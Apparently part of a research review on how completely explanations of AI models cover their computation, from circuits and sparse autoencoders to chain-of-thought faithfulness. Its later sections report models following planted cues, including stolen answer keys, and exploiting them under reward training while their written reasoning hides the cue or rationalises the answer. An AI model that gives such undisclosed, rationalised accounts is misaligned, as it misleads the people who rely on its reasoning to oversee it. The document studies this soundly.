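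Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found that even surrogates built in good faith can closely match a neural network's predictions without reproducing what makes the network more accurate than simpler models. In several cases, the surrogates predicted the true values less well than a linear model trained directly on the data. Small differences between a surrogate's predictions and the network's may therefore contain most of what the network learned beyond the obvious patterns.

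### Can people predict the model?

A surrogate is a computer program, so its fidelity measures only how well a program can predict the model's output. Simulatability measures how well a person can. In forward simulation, participants see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and predict what the model will do when the input changes.

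Results for image classifiers have been poor. Nauta and Seifert describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues that compared two kinds of explanation. Some participants saw heatmaps from Grad-CAM or from BagNet, a classifier that adds up evidence from small image patches. Others saw learned example parts, including those from ProtoTree, a decision tree that checks whether a picture contains parts such as a certain beak.

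Participants correctly predicted the model's output 43% (ProtoTree) to 48% (Grad-CAM) of the time when the model had classified the picture correctly, and 33% (BagNet and ProtoTree) to 36% (Grad-CAM) of the time when it was wrong.

Nauta and Seifert's summary gives no chance level, so the figures are hard to judge. Guessing would be right half the time with two options and a quarter of the time with four, so 43% could mean that the explanations misled people or that they helped. Scores may be lower for the model's mistakes because people who recognise the object can name it without using the explanation, which works only when the model is right.

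ProtoTree's result is striking because the tree that participants saw is the one that makes the decision, so its output-completeness is perfect by the usual measures. It lacked what Nauta and Seifert call human-output-completeness, which means that a person can get from the explanation to the output. They suggest locating the example parts more precisely and showing several pictures of each. They also cite a more encouraging study by Hase and Bansal, who found that examples helped people with counterfactual simulation. That study used text and tables, and its prototypes were complete examples instead of parts.

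People who rely on a surrogate can also repeat its errors. Someone who learned the bank's income rule and applied it perfectly would correctly predict the decision for every salaried applicant but only half of the self-employed ones. Balagopalan and colleagues simulated decisions made with the help of explanations and found that larger fidelity gaps may lead to larger differences in accuracy between groups.

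When an explanation has to be short, its designer may need to choose between describing the whole model approximately and describing part of it exactly. Kulesza and colleagues found that completeness mattered for people's understanding. For the bank, this favours a summary that mentions both income and account history, even if it simplifies how they affect the decision, over a precise description of the rule for salaried applicants. But their qualitative study does not settle how much inaccuracy a designer can accept in exchange for completeness.

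## How much of a network's internal computation do explanations cover?

Reasoning-completeness has two extremes. The bank's four-leaf decision tree covers none of the network's internal computation. A printout of every parameter covers all of it but is no use to a reader, because even GPT-2 small, a commonly studied language model, has 117 million parameters.

Most methods fall in between. They describe the computation in units larger than a parameter, such as concepts, features or components, and measure how much of it these units account for. A score of 80% can mean different things depending on the unit and what the researchers count.

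### Concepts that carry the prediction

*On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) measures how much of a model's accuracy depends on information that a few concepts contain. The method splits the network at one layer. The first part turns the input into activations, and the second turns those activations into a prediction. A concept is a direction in the space of activations, such as one shared by pictures that contain grass.

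The researchers record how strongly each part of an input matches each concept and discard everything else. A small extra network, g, tries to rebuild the activations from these concept scores, and the second part of the original network makes a prediction from the result. The completeness score is:

η = (A_concepts − A_chance) / (A_model − A_chance)

Here A_concepts is the best accuracy any g can achieve from the concepts alone, A_model is the original model's accuracy, and A_chance is the accuracy of random guessing.

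For a film-review classifier with 90% accuracy, four concepts were enough for a completeness score of 0.97. Since chance is 50%, the concepts alone must have given an accuracy of about 89%. Yeh and colleagues also tested the concepts by adding phrases typical of each one to the end of reviews. Phrases from a harshly critical concept lowered the average prediction from 0.516 to 0.103, and phrases from a strongly positive one raised it to 0.678.

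Concepts can matter even if their score is zero. Suppose a model outputs 1 when an odd number of ten independent concepts are present, each with a probability of one half. Someone who knows whether nine of them are present can't predict the output better than chance, because the tenth decides whether the total is odd. The nine concepts together therefore score 0, and all ten together score 1. Yeh and colleagues divide the total score among the concepts with Shapley values, which would give each of the ten 0.1.

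The score measures whether the concepts contain enough information at one layer. It doesn't show how the earlier layers detect the concepts or how the later layers combine them. Some of the computation may also happen in g, which had 500 hidden units in the experiments. The formula uses accuracy on the correct labels rather than agreement with the model's predictions, so four concepts could match a model's 90% accuracy but lead to mistakes on different reviews.

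### What sparse autoencoders leave out

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for more meaningful units. An autoencoder rewrites a vector of activations, x, as a sum of features:

x ≈ x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b

Each d is one feature's direction, each z is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. Training keeps the reconstruction x̂ close to x while limiting how many features are active at once. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with 73,728 features on one layer of Google's language model Gemma-2-2B, aiming for between 80 and 320 active features at a time.

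The unexplained remainder is x − x̂. Researchers usually report its size through the explained variance, where E is the average over many activations:

explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always predicting the average activation scores 0. Researchers can also put the reconstruction back into the language model and measure how much of its ability to predict text it keeps, which is called loss recovered. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports loss recovered values of 0.92 to 0.97. In one comparison, a hundred times as much training data raised the value only from 0.948 to 0.958.

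Neither measure shows that the autoencoder has found the features the model uses. Korznikov and colleagues tested this with artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time. In their more realistic setting, where some features were much rarer than others, four autoencoder designs each explained 71% of the variance. The best recovered 43% of the true features, and the other three recovered only 7% to 9%. They found the most frequent features and missed the rare ones, which contribute little to the total variance.

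Korznikov and colleagues also used real language models to compare ordinary autoencoders with autoencoders that had some parts fixed at random values or kept close to them.

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability, scored automatically | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding known concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted changes to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

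The partly random versions could still learn a good deal. The loosest one let each direction move up to 37 degrees from its random starting point, which is enough to reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a different, useful direction. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The results are still a problem for the usual scores, because features that were free to move anywhere and features that were not get nearly the same scores.

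### Attribution graphs

A list of features doesn't show how the model uses them. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, therefore traces how features affect one another. The researchers train a transcoder to imitate a language model's MLP layers, which process each token separately. An autoencoder rebuilds activations at one point in the network, whereas a transcoder uses features to predict a layer's output. In their preferred version, the cross-layer transcoder, each feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and every later one.

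For a single prompt, the researchers draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the possible next tokens, and its links show how much each node contributes to another. Where the features fail to reproduce a layer's output, the researchers add an error node to make up the difference. The graph then gives exactly the same output as the model, however little the features explain. Without error nodes, the best feature-based replacement for an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of the test prompts.

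Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) gives the definitions:

- The completeness score is the share of each node's input that comes from features or input tokens instead of error nodes. Nodes with more influence on the output count for more.
- The replacement score is the share of the paths from the input to the output that pass only through features, with stronger paths counting for more.

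If every node gets 80% of its input from features or tokens and 20% from error nodes, the completeness score is 0.8. But if every path also has three steps, only 0.8³, or 51%, of the influence can be traced all the way back to the input.

| Transcoder | Completeness | Replacement | Average path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 | 2.3 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 | 3.7 |

Ameisen and colleagues give these values with their example graphs for transcoders with 10 million features. The path lengths and the scores come from different examples, but the path lengths suggest why the replacement scores are so far apart. Raising each completeness score to the power of the path length gives about 0.60 for the cross-layer transcoder and 0.40 for the per-layer one, close to the reported replacement scores. Much of the cross-layer transcoder's advantage may therefore come from its shorter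 paths.

Shorter paths are easier to read but can misrepresent the model. For a prompt about Copenhagen, the per-layer graph contained a chain of seven steps in which similar features activated one another. The cross-layer graph reduced this chain to features in the first layer. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the model does work through such a chain, the shorter graph is unfaithful to the model.

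Full graphs can have millions of links, so researchers remove the less influential nodes and count them as errors. For one prompt, the completeness score was 0.87 for a graph with 236 nodes, 0.70 for one with 55, and 0.58 for one with 27.

Other groups have since built their own versions. A joint report by five organisations, with an opening section by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, gives a replacement score of 0.723 for one kind of transcoder on GPT-2, with about 23% of the variance unexplained. Extra training brought the replacement model's predictions closer to GPT-2's but lowered the replacement score to 0.705, so it did not make more of the computation traceable.

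The scores also leave out anything the graph can't represent. Attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, is fixed in these graphs, so they don't show why the model attended to one token instead of another. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model when World War II ended and gave it three possible answers. In the graph, the answer "B" traced back to features for text that follows the letter B, but not to whatever identified 1945 as the right year. That omission doesn't create an error node or lower either score. A later update in Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online journal, introduces a way to break down attention too.

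Coverage is often worse for unusual prompts. When Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a garbled request for malware, almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a post on the forum LessWrong, likewise points out that error nodes matter most for complex, rare or unfamiliar prompts.

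Even where features cover the computation, they only approximate it. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes inside the original model and the replacement model. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the differences grew substantially over further layers.

### Circuits and backups

A circuit can also consist of the model's own components. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right answer is "Mary". The model's lead, which is the score for the right name minus the score for the other name, averaged 3.56.

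"Interpretability in the Wild" proposed a circuit for how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output.

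To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This removes information about who is who but keeps the grammar. The model kept 87% of the lead. They left all the MLP layers in place, and the model fails without those, so the circuit's 26 heads can't do the task alone.

The figure also depends on how many prompts researchers average over. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* reproduced the 87% only with about four prompts, and larger samples gave higher scores.

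A circuit can reproduce the model's behaviour and still omit a mechanism. Suppose a model outputs 1 if either part A or part B works. A circuit containing only A also outputs 1, so it passes the preservation check, which tests whether the circuit reproduces the model's output. If researchers remove A from both, the model still outputs 1 because B works, but the circuit does not.

| Parts removed | Model | Circuit {A} | Circuit {A, B} |
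|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | Not tested | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | Not tested | 0 |

Wang and colleagues turned this into a criterion for completeness. If M is the model, C is the circuit and F is the average lead, then for every set of parts K in the circuit, the following should be small:

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

In the example, removing A gives |0 − 1| = 1 for the circuit {A}. The circuit {A, B} scores 0 whatever is removed. The criterion is much stricter than a single deletion check because it covers every possible K. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so researchers can test only a sample.

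When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers in GPT-2 small, the lead fell by only 5% because backup heads took over. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. The incompleteness score was then low for random sets of heads and for whole groups with the same function. But it reached 3.09, or 87% of the original lead, when an algorithm chose heads one by one to maximize it. The circuit was therefore still incomplete, and the sets of heads that showed this had no obvious interpretation.

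A simpler circuit without the backup heads came within 0.1 of the model's lead, while the full circuit was 0.46 away. The simpler circuit was therefore more faithful by this measure, but it was less complete and did much worse when the researchers removed random sets or whole groups of heads.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (*Conditional Co-Ablation*, 2026) search for backups by measuring the effect of removing each head, first in the intact model and then after removing the main heads. They rank the heads by how much the effect grows. In the example, removing B has no effect while A works, but changes the output from 1 to 0 once A is gone. Removing an irrelevant part has no effect in either case. They also proved that measurements of single parts in the intact model can't always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant part.

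On GPT-2 small, the method ranked a known backup head above another head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact model. That figure fell to 40% when researchers first removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so the method depends on already knowing which main heads to remove. Adding the heads it found to an incomplete circuit cut incompleteness by about half, from 0.47 to 0.24.

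*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes circuits in terms of logic gates and finds that OR gates typically link backup paths. It combines breaking parts of a working model with restoring parts of a broken one. In the example, breaking B in the working model changes nothing, but restoring B in a model where both parts are broken brings the output back.

### Benchmark results

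Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that study models' internals, measure the faithfulness of a circuit as:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m measures performance on the task and ∅ is the model with every component knocked out. A circuit that matches the full model scores 1. Mueller and colleagues calculate f for circuits of different sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. They report the average of f, where higher is better, and the average distance between f and 1, where lower is better.

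A circuit with f = 1.3 would raise the first score but count as 0.3 away from the model on the second. The value of f can exceed 1 when researchers leave out components that work against the right answer. Wang and colleagues found two attention heads in GPT-2 small that do this. A complete account of the model's computation would have to include them, even though an account of how the model succeeds could leave them out.

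In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), a circuit of 79 heads kept about 60% of the model's lead for the right answer. An enlarged circuit of 189 heads did better than the intact model, and the paper calls it complete within the layers studied. The distance score, however, counts doing better than the model as a mismatch.

On MIB's circuit tasks, the best methods either estimated each component's effect on the output or trained a mask to select components. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a competition based on MIB, combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well. MIB also tests whether features locate a specific concept inside the model. On this test, sparse autoencoder features did no better than ordinary neurons, and a method that learned from labelled examples did best.

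Small circuits can account for a good part of a model's answer to one question. *Query Circuits* (2025) found circuits with 1.3% of the connections in Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, that scored around 0.6 on the paper's measure of faithfulness for multiple-choice questions. But a circuit may not account for the model's answers to slightly different prompts. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a circuit with 5% of GPT-2's connections scored 0.07 on sentences about two people and −0.62 on sentences about three.

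Some high completeness scores measure whether a circuit is necessary, not how much of the computation it covers. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses "completeness" in this sense, and reports that removing the circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of 75 cases. This shows that the model needs the circuit, but the circuit could still be only a small part of the mechanism, because removing one essential step is enough to break a long calculation.

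The benchmarks for features also have problems. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders, and concluded that researchers should stop using two of its measures. At some settings, autoencoders scored worse on both the longer they were trained. On one of the two, a typical score was 0.094, but two autoencoders' scores had to differ by 0.083 for a single test of each to reliably tell them apart. Only 7 of 34 measures clearly distinguished variants of one design, and 4 of those 7 measured only reconstruction.

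### Explaining every part and every combination

Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, propose a standard for a full explanation. They represent a model as a graph of operations and require two kinds of coverage:

- Structural coverage means that every operation belongs to a part with its own explanation.
- Compositional coverage means that there is also an explanation of how the parts combine, up to the whole model.

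Each explanation must include a claim about what a part of the network, or a combination of parts, does, and evidence for that claim that the intended audience accepts. If one part of a medical model calculates risk from age and another calculates it from blood pressure, a full explanation must also include whether the model adds or multiplies the two risks.

Complete structural coverage doesn't guarantee that people can understand a model. In a linear formula with 10,000 features, each coefficient has a simple explanation, so structural coverage is complete. It is also true that all 10,000 contributions add up, but saying so doesn't help anyone understand the model. Merry and colleagues think such a model would be explainable if its features formed meaningful groups, such as laboratory results and medications.

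They applied the standard to PREDICT, a model of cardiovascular risk that about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use. Their explanation has 12 claims about individual predictors, four about groups of predictors, and one about how everything combines. They drafted it with generative AI and checked it by hand.

It is much harder to see how this would work for a large neural network. Merry and colleagues give the example of a small network with 336 connections, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. Even this network has about 10¹⁰¹ possible sets of connections, and its design doesn't indicate which ones form meaningful parts.

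That number alone doesn't make the search impractical, because circuit researchers score components individually instead of trying every set, and Gong and colleagues' method needs only a few runs of the model per head. Explaining how components combine is a bigger obstacle. If someone explained all 73,728 features of one autoencoder and then merged the explanations in groups of ten until one remained, they would need about 8,200 further explanations of how the groups combine. AI systems could draft these, but people would still have to check the evidence, and the groups would have to be meaningful. The result would cover only the part of one layer that the autoencoder reconstructs.

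Merry and colleagues don't claim that a model that fails their standard is unexplainable. They suggest that researchers could report partial coverage, such as the share of a model's structure they have explained, but warn against relying on such percentages because it is hard to know in advance which part matters most.

### When part of the computation is enough

Lindsey and colleagues think researchers can learn something useful without a complete account. They compare the study of AI models to biology, where a theory can predict the course of a disease without describing every molecule. They consider current tools imperfect but already good enough to answer many important questions, as long as researchers check the answers with experiments.

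Wang and colleagues' circuit supports this argument. It failed the hardest completeness test, but it suggested that GPT-2 finds the right name by ruling out the name that appears twice. When the researchers tested sentences in which both names appeared twice, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the original sentences. Mentioning the wrong name a third time instead did not cause this problem, so the added length was not the cause.

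A partial explanation can show that a mechanism contributes to a behaviour, but it can't rule out other contributors, which an engineer needs to do before trying to remove the behaviour. If someone deleted GPT-2's three name movers to stop it from completing these sentences correctly, the backups would take over.

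## Do language models' written explanations pass these tests?

A language model can explain its own answers in prose, and researchers can test these explanations like those from any other method. The model may write its reasoning before the answer (a chain of thought) or give reasons afterwards when asked. Either way, it produces the explanation by predicting text, and nothing guarantees that the text describes the computation behind the answer.

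Asking a model for reasons can also change its answer. In an experiment on affordable housing, *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) found that between a fifth and more than a third of the choices studied changed when three models had to give a rationale first. Reasons written first may therefore explain a different decision from the one the model would have made without them.

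### The hint experiment

It is hard to check whether a written explanation is complete, because nobody has a full list of what influenced the answer. The hint experiment gets around this by adding an influence that researchers know about. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran it in four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a wrong answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B.
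3. Keep only the cases where the model switched to the answer in the cue.
4. Count how often the written reasoning credits the cue.

If this mention rate is 25%, three quarters of the explanations leave out something that probably changed the answer.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. By Young's account, they found that models regularly followed cues that their explanations never mentioned, such as a pattern in the positions of the right answers. In 2025, Anthropic tested two reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. The mention rate was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. When training with rewards made a model exploit cues more often, the mention rate stayed below 2%.

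Young tested 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights, some released in early 2026, on 498 questions. The mention rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size did not predict its rate well. The table shows the results for five cues. For one column, Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether the reasoning depended on the cue. For the other, a program searched for keywords and passed any text without them to three other language models.

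| Cue | Cases | Claude as judge | Keywords, then three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Young concludes that models are less likely to disclose social pressure, such as a professor's opinion, than rule-breaking. This conclusion depends on the judge, because the professor's opinion has the second-lowest disclosure rate under one judge and the highest under the other. A chain of thought that mentions the professor and then argues for the suggested answer on other grounds would pass a keyword search, but a stricter judge might reject it.

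The choice of judge can also change which model ranks highest. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) reports that Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the keyword method and seventh when Claude was the judge. Rates from different studies are even harder to compare. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's experiment, almost twice its rate in Anthropic's. Young suggests that more explicit cues, a broader definition of a mention and updates to the model may all have contributed.

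A user who sees only the final answer gets a less complete explanation. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought referred to the cue, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

Young ran each version of a question once, so some of the switches may have had nothing to do with the cue. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, sampled each question ten times with the cue and ten times without it. They then asked two Qwen models, running without a chain of thought, why they had given their answers. Some of the questions were posts from people asking whether they had behaved badly, followed by the user's own opinion as the cue. When this opinion had changed the verdict, the larger model never credited it and the smaller one credited it 1% of the time. For cues in exam questions, the rates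 were 38% for the larger model and 9% for the smaller one.

Karvonen and colleagues also included cases where the cue agreed with the answer the model would have given anyway. They had Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, explain the Qwen models' verdicts from the transcripts. Its explanations attributed every verdict to the user's opinion, whether or not the opinion had made a difference. The mention rate was 100%, but the explanations were as uninformative as the bank's "income" because they were the same for both kinds of case. A high mention rate is good evidence only if the rate is low when the cue had no effect.

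### Do the reasons change with the answer?

Language models easily pass a test that only requires different explanations for different answers, because they can argue for almost anything. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), researchers instructed models to defend a given answer "no matter what", and to argue against it in the same way. These arguments changed how plausible people and other models found the answer.

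A stricter test is whether a model applies the same reasons consistently. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions with opposite correct answers, such as whether X is south of Y and whether Y is south of X.

Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always answered correctly that the Ajay River in India is not south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. In one response, its explanation was that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. But when the researchers asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it incorrectly answered "no" 63% of the time. In one of these responses, its explanation was that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents.

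Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful if the model was right at least 50 percentage points more often on one question than the other and the errors matched a general bias towards "yes" or "no" on questions of that type. The rate of unfaithful pairs was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short chain of thought. A measure that rewarded different explanations would miss this fault, because the arguments about the river and the salt flat are very different.

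The order of the names could affect which facts a model recalls, and the chain of thought could then accurately report those wrong facts rather than invent reasons for an answer that was already determined. In the typical model, about half of the unfaithful pairs involved inconsistent facts without a change of argument, so this could explain many of them. It can't explain the roughly 18% where the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed. Arcuschin and colleagues also found that they could partly detect the lean towards "yes" or "no" inside the model before it started writing.

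Researchers can also change one detail of a case and check whether the stated reason accounts for the new answer. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. With the genders swapped, it chose to swerve. The principle applies equally to both cases, so it can't explain the difference, just as Smith's syphilis can't explain why he rather than Doe developed paresis. However, the researchers sampled each answer only once, so this reversal could be due to chance.

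Chance is less likely to explain an example from Karvonen and colleagues, who asked Qwen3-8B to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. When *Phineas and Ferb* was first on the list, the model chose it in all 30 responses, and its chain of thought attributed the choice to the show's popularity. When the researchers moved the show to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

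### Predicting related answers

These tests check for particular faults. A more general test is whether a reader can use the explanation to predict what the model will do next. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), Chen, Zhong and colleagues call this counterfactual simulatability, which extends the simulatability tests used for other explanation methods.

For example, GPT-4 said it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca and explained that people in Muslim-majority countries don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 said it wasn't. The explanation was sensible but misleading about how the model would answer a similar question.

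To measure this, Chen and colleagues had language models write questions related to each explanation. They kept the questions for which the explanation implied an answer, and calculated two scores:

precision = (questions where the implied answer matches the model's answer) / (questions kept)

generality = 1 − (average similarity between the questions kept)

If an explanation implies answers to five questions and the model gives four of those answers, the explanation's precision is 80%. An explanation is more general when the questions are more varied, so "people there don't eat meat" is more general than "people there don't eat pork".

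The table shows precision for two tasks, each with two possible answers. One was to answer yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, and the other was to choose which of two responses people would prefer.

| Task | GPT-3.5, reasons first | GPT-3.5, reasons after | GPT-4, reasons first | GPT-4, reasons after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions | 77.3% | 76.8% | 81.1% | 83.9% |
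| Preferred responses | 86.3% | 85.2% | 93.0% | 91.5% |

Reasons written before the answer were no more precise overall than reasons written after it. Precision was also almost unrelated to how plausible people found an explanation (correlation of about 0.01). This supports the argument in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) that a convincing rationale doesn't show that a model has identified the source of its decision.

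Generality is harder to interpret because the score depends on how researchers measure similarity. For the yes-or-no questions, two measures based on shared wording gave scores of 0.73 and 0.66, but a measure based on meaning gave 0.30. For the preferred responses, the same three measures gave 0.93, 0.90 and 0.65. General explanations were no more or less precise than narrow ones.

Chen and colleagues also forced a model to justify the answer it had not chosen on questions it had answered correctly. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, worse than guessing. This is better evidence of contrastivity than a difference in wording, because explanations of the chosen answers matched the model's later behaviour more often than the forced ones did.

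Precision has no baseline, however, because a reader might predict the answers equally well without the explanation. Mayne and colleagues therefore compared predictions made with and without it:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, it removes 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%.

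They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. Most were profiles of patients, employees or customers that differed in one or two features. Five other language models acted as readers. Every model's explanations helped the readers, with gains from 11% to 37%. The average gain ranged from 6% for moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes cases. Between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five readers. Random variation in the models' answers accounted for some, but not most, of the remaining errors.

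Any sensible explanation of the same answer might produce much of the gain. To check, Mayne and colleagues grouped the models into five families, such as GPT-5 and Gemma 3, and replaced each explanation with one from another family's model that had given the same answer. The gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models, and by between 1.7 and 3.0 percentage points for the other families. Models therefore seem to have some useful information about themselves, but explanations from other families' models produced about nine tenths of the gain.

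Karvonen and colleagues found no gain on a different kind of case, unexpected behaviour in responses to real users' prompts. They tested possible causes of this behaviour by editing the prompts. For instance, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then asked two Qwen models to explain behaviour of this kind. The explanations didn't help any of five readers predict which edits would change it.

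The two results are compatible. A patient's profile lists all the likely reasons, and a model's reasons often resemble the ones a reader would guess. Karvonen and colleagues selected behaviour because it was surprising, so the obvious reason was less likely to be right. After the models were trained on explanations backed by such experiments, their new explanations helped weaker readers but misled the strongest ones, because the explanations made specific predictions that were often wrong.

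### What an omission shows

Some researchers have concluded from the low mention rates that chains of thought are unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reply in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that an explanation that omits a cue is incomplete but can still be accurate about everything it includes.

Their first experiment with small models reproduced the usual result, with at least 80% of explanations leaving out the cue. They then replaced each chain of thought that left out the cue with an ellipsis. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, and in one it changed 60%. Where the answer changed, the written steps had affected it, even though they didn't mention the cue.

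They also sampled many explanations for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* samples would mention the cue. When the cue was a professor's opinion, the chance reached almost 90% for Gemma-3-4B with 16 samples but stayed below 50% for two Llama models. When the cue was in metadata or visual marks, extra samples made little difference. Zaman and Srivastava take the increase with more samples as a sign that many explanations are incomplete rather than unfaithful.

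This evidence is weaker than it looks. If each explanation independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, the chance of at least one mention in 16 samples would be about 89%. That chance rises with more samples whatever the reason for the omissions. A user normally sees only one explanation, which would leave out the professor 87% of the time.

A third experiment separated two routes by which a cue can affect the answer. The direct effect is the change in the hinted answer's probability when researchers add the cue but keep the original chain of thought. The indirect effect is the change when they leave out the cue but insert the chain of thought that the model wrote with the cue present. Suppose the probability is 0.1 at first, 0.4 with only the cue added, and 0.3 with only the new chain of thought. The direct effect is then 0.3 and the indirect effect is 0.2.

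When the cue was the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three small models on all three datasets. Direct effects were often about as large, and generally larger for cues in metadata. Where the direct effect was larger, most of the cue's influence bypassed the written steps, so a chain of thought could describe those steps accurately without mentioning that influence.

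An indirect effect shows that the written steps influenced the answer, but not that they were the model's original reasons. If the professor's opinion led a model to write a one-sided argument for B, that argument, though a rationalisation, could make B more likely even without the cue. The language model that checked for mentions was also unreliable, as only 36% of the mentions it reported were real and it found only 31% of those that existed. The ellipsis test's results still held when the researchers kept only explanations that contained none of the cue's words.

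Another reply is that hint experiments are too easy. When a cue gives away the answer, the model has nothing to work out and no need to write about the cue, but it may have to write out the steps of a long calculation to get the answer at all. Von Arx, Deng and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued more broadly in a 2025 post that chains of thought can be highly informative even if they are "unfaithful".

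Some evidence fits this reply. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) re-examines a test by Lanham and colleagues, who checked whether models gave the same answer without their written steps. Above about 13 billion parameters, larger models depended less on the steps and so scored as less faithful. But a model that can get the answer without the steps will give the same answer either way, so the score partly measures how easy the question is.

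Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, though. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that the cases where the steps made no difference were mostly those where a model strongly favoured one answer from the start, while unfaithful reasoning by itself was more common when the initial preference was weak. A model's written reasoning can also be incomplete on a hard problem. Arcuschin and colleagues asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet for every positive whole number n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. It tried one example with n = 2, which failed, and stated that there were no solutions for any n above 1. The conclusion was right, but the written steps did not establish it. The model may have guessed or remembered the answer, in which case it didn't need to write out the reasoning even though the problem was difficult.

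Hint experiments may also become less useful as models improve. Mayne and colleagues point out that newer models follow planted cues less often, which leaves fewer cases to count. If a model ignored every cue, its mention rate could not be calculated, but its explanations could still omit other influences.

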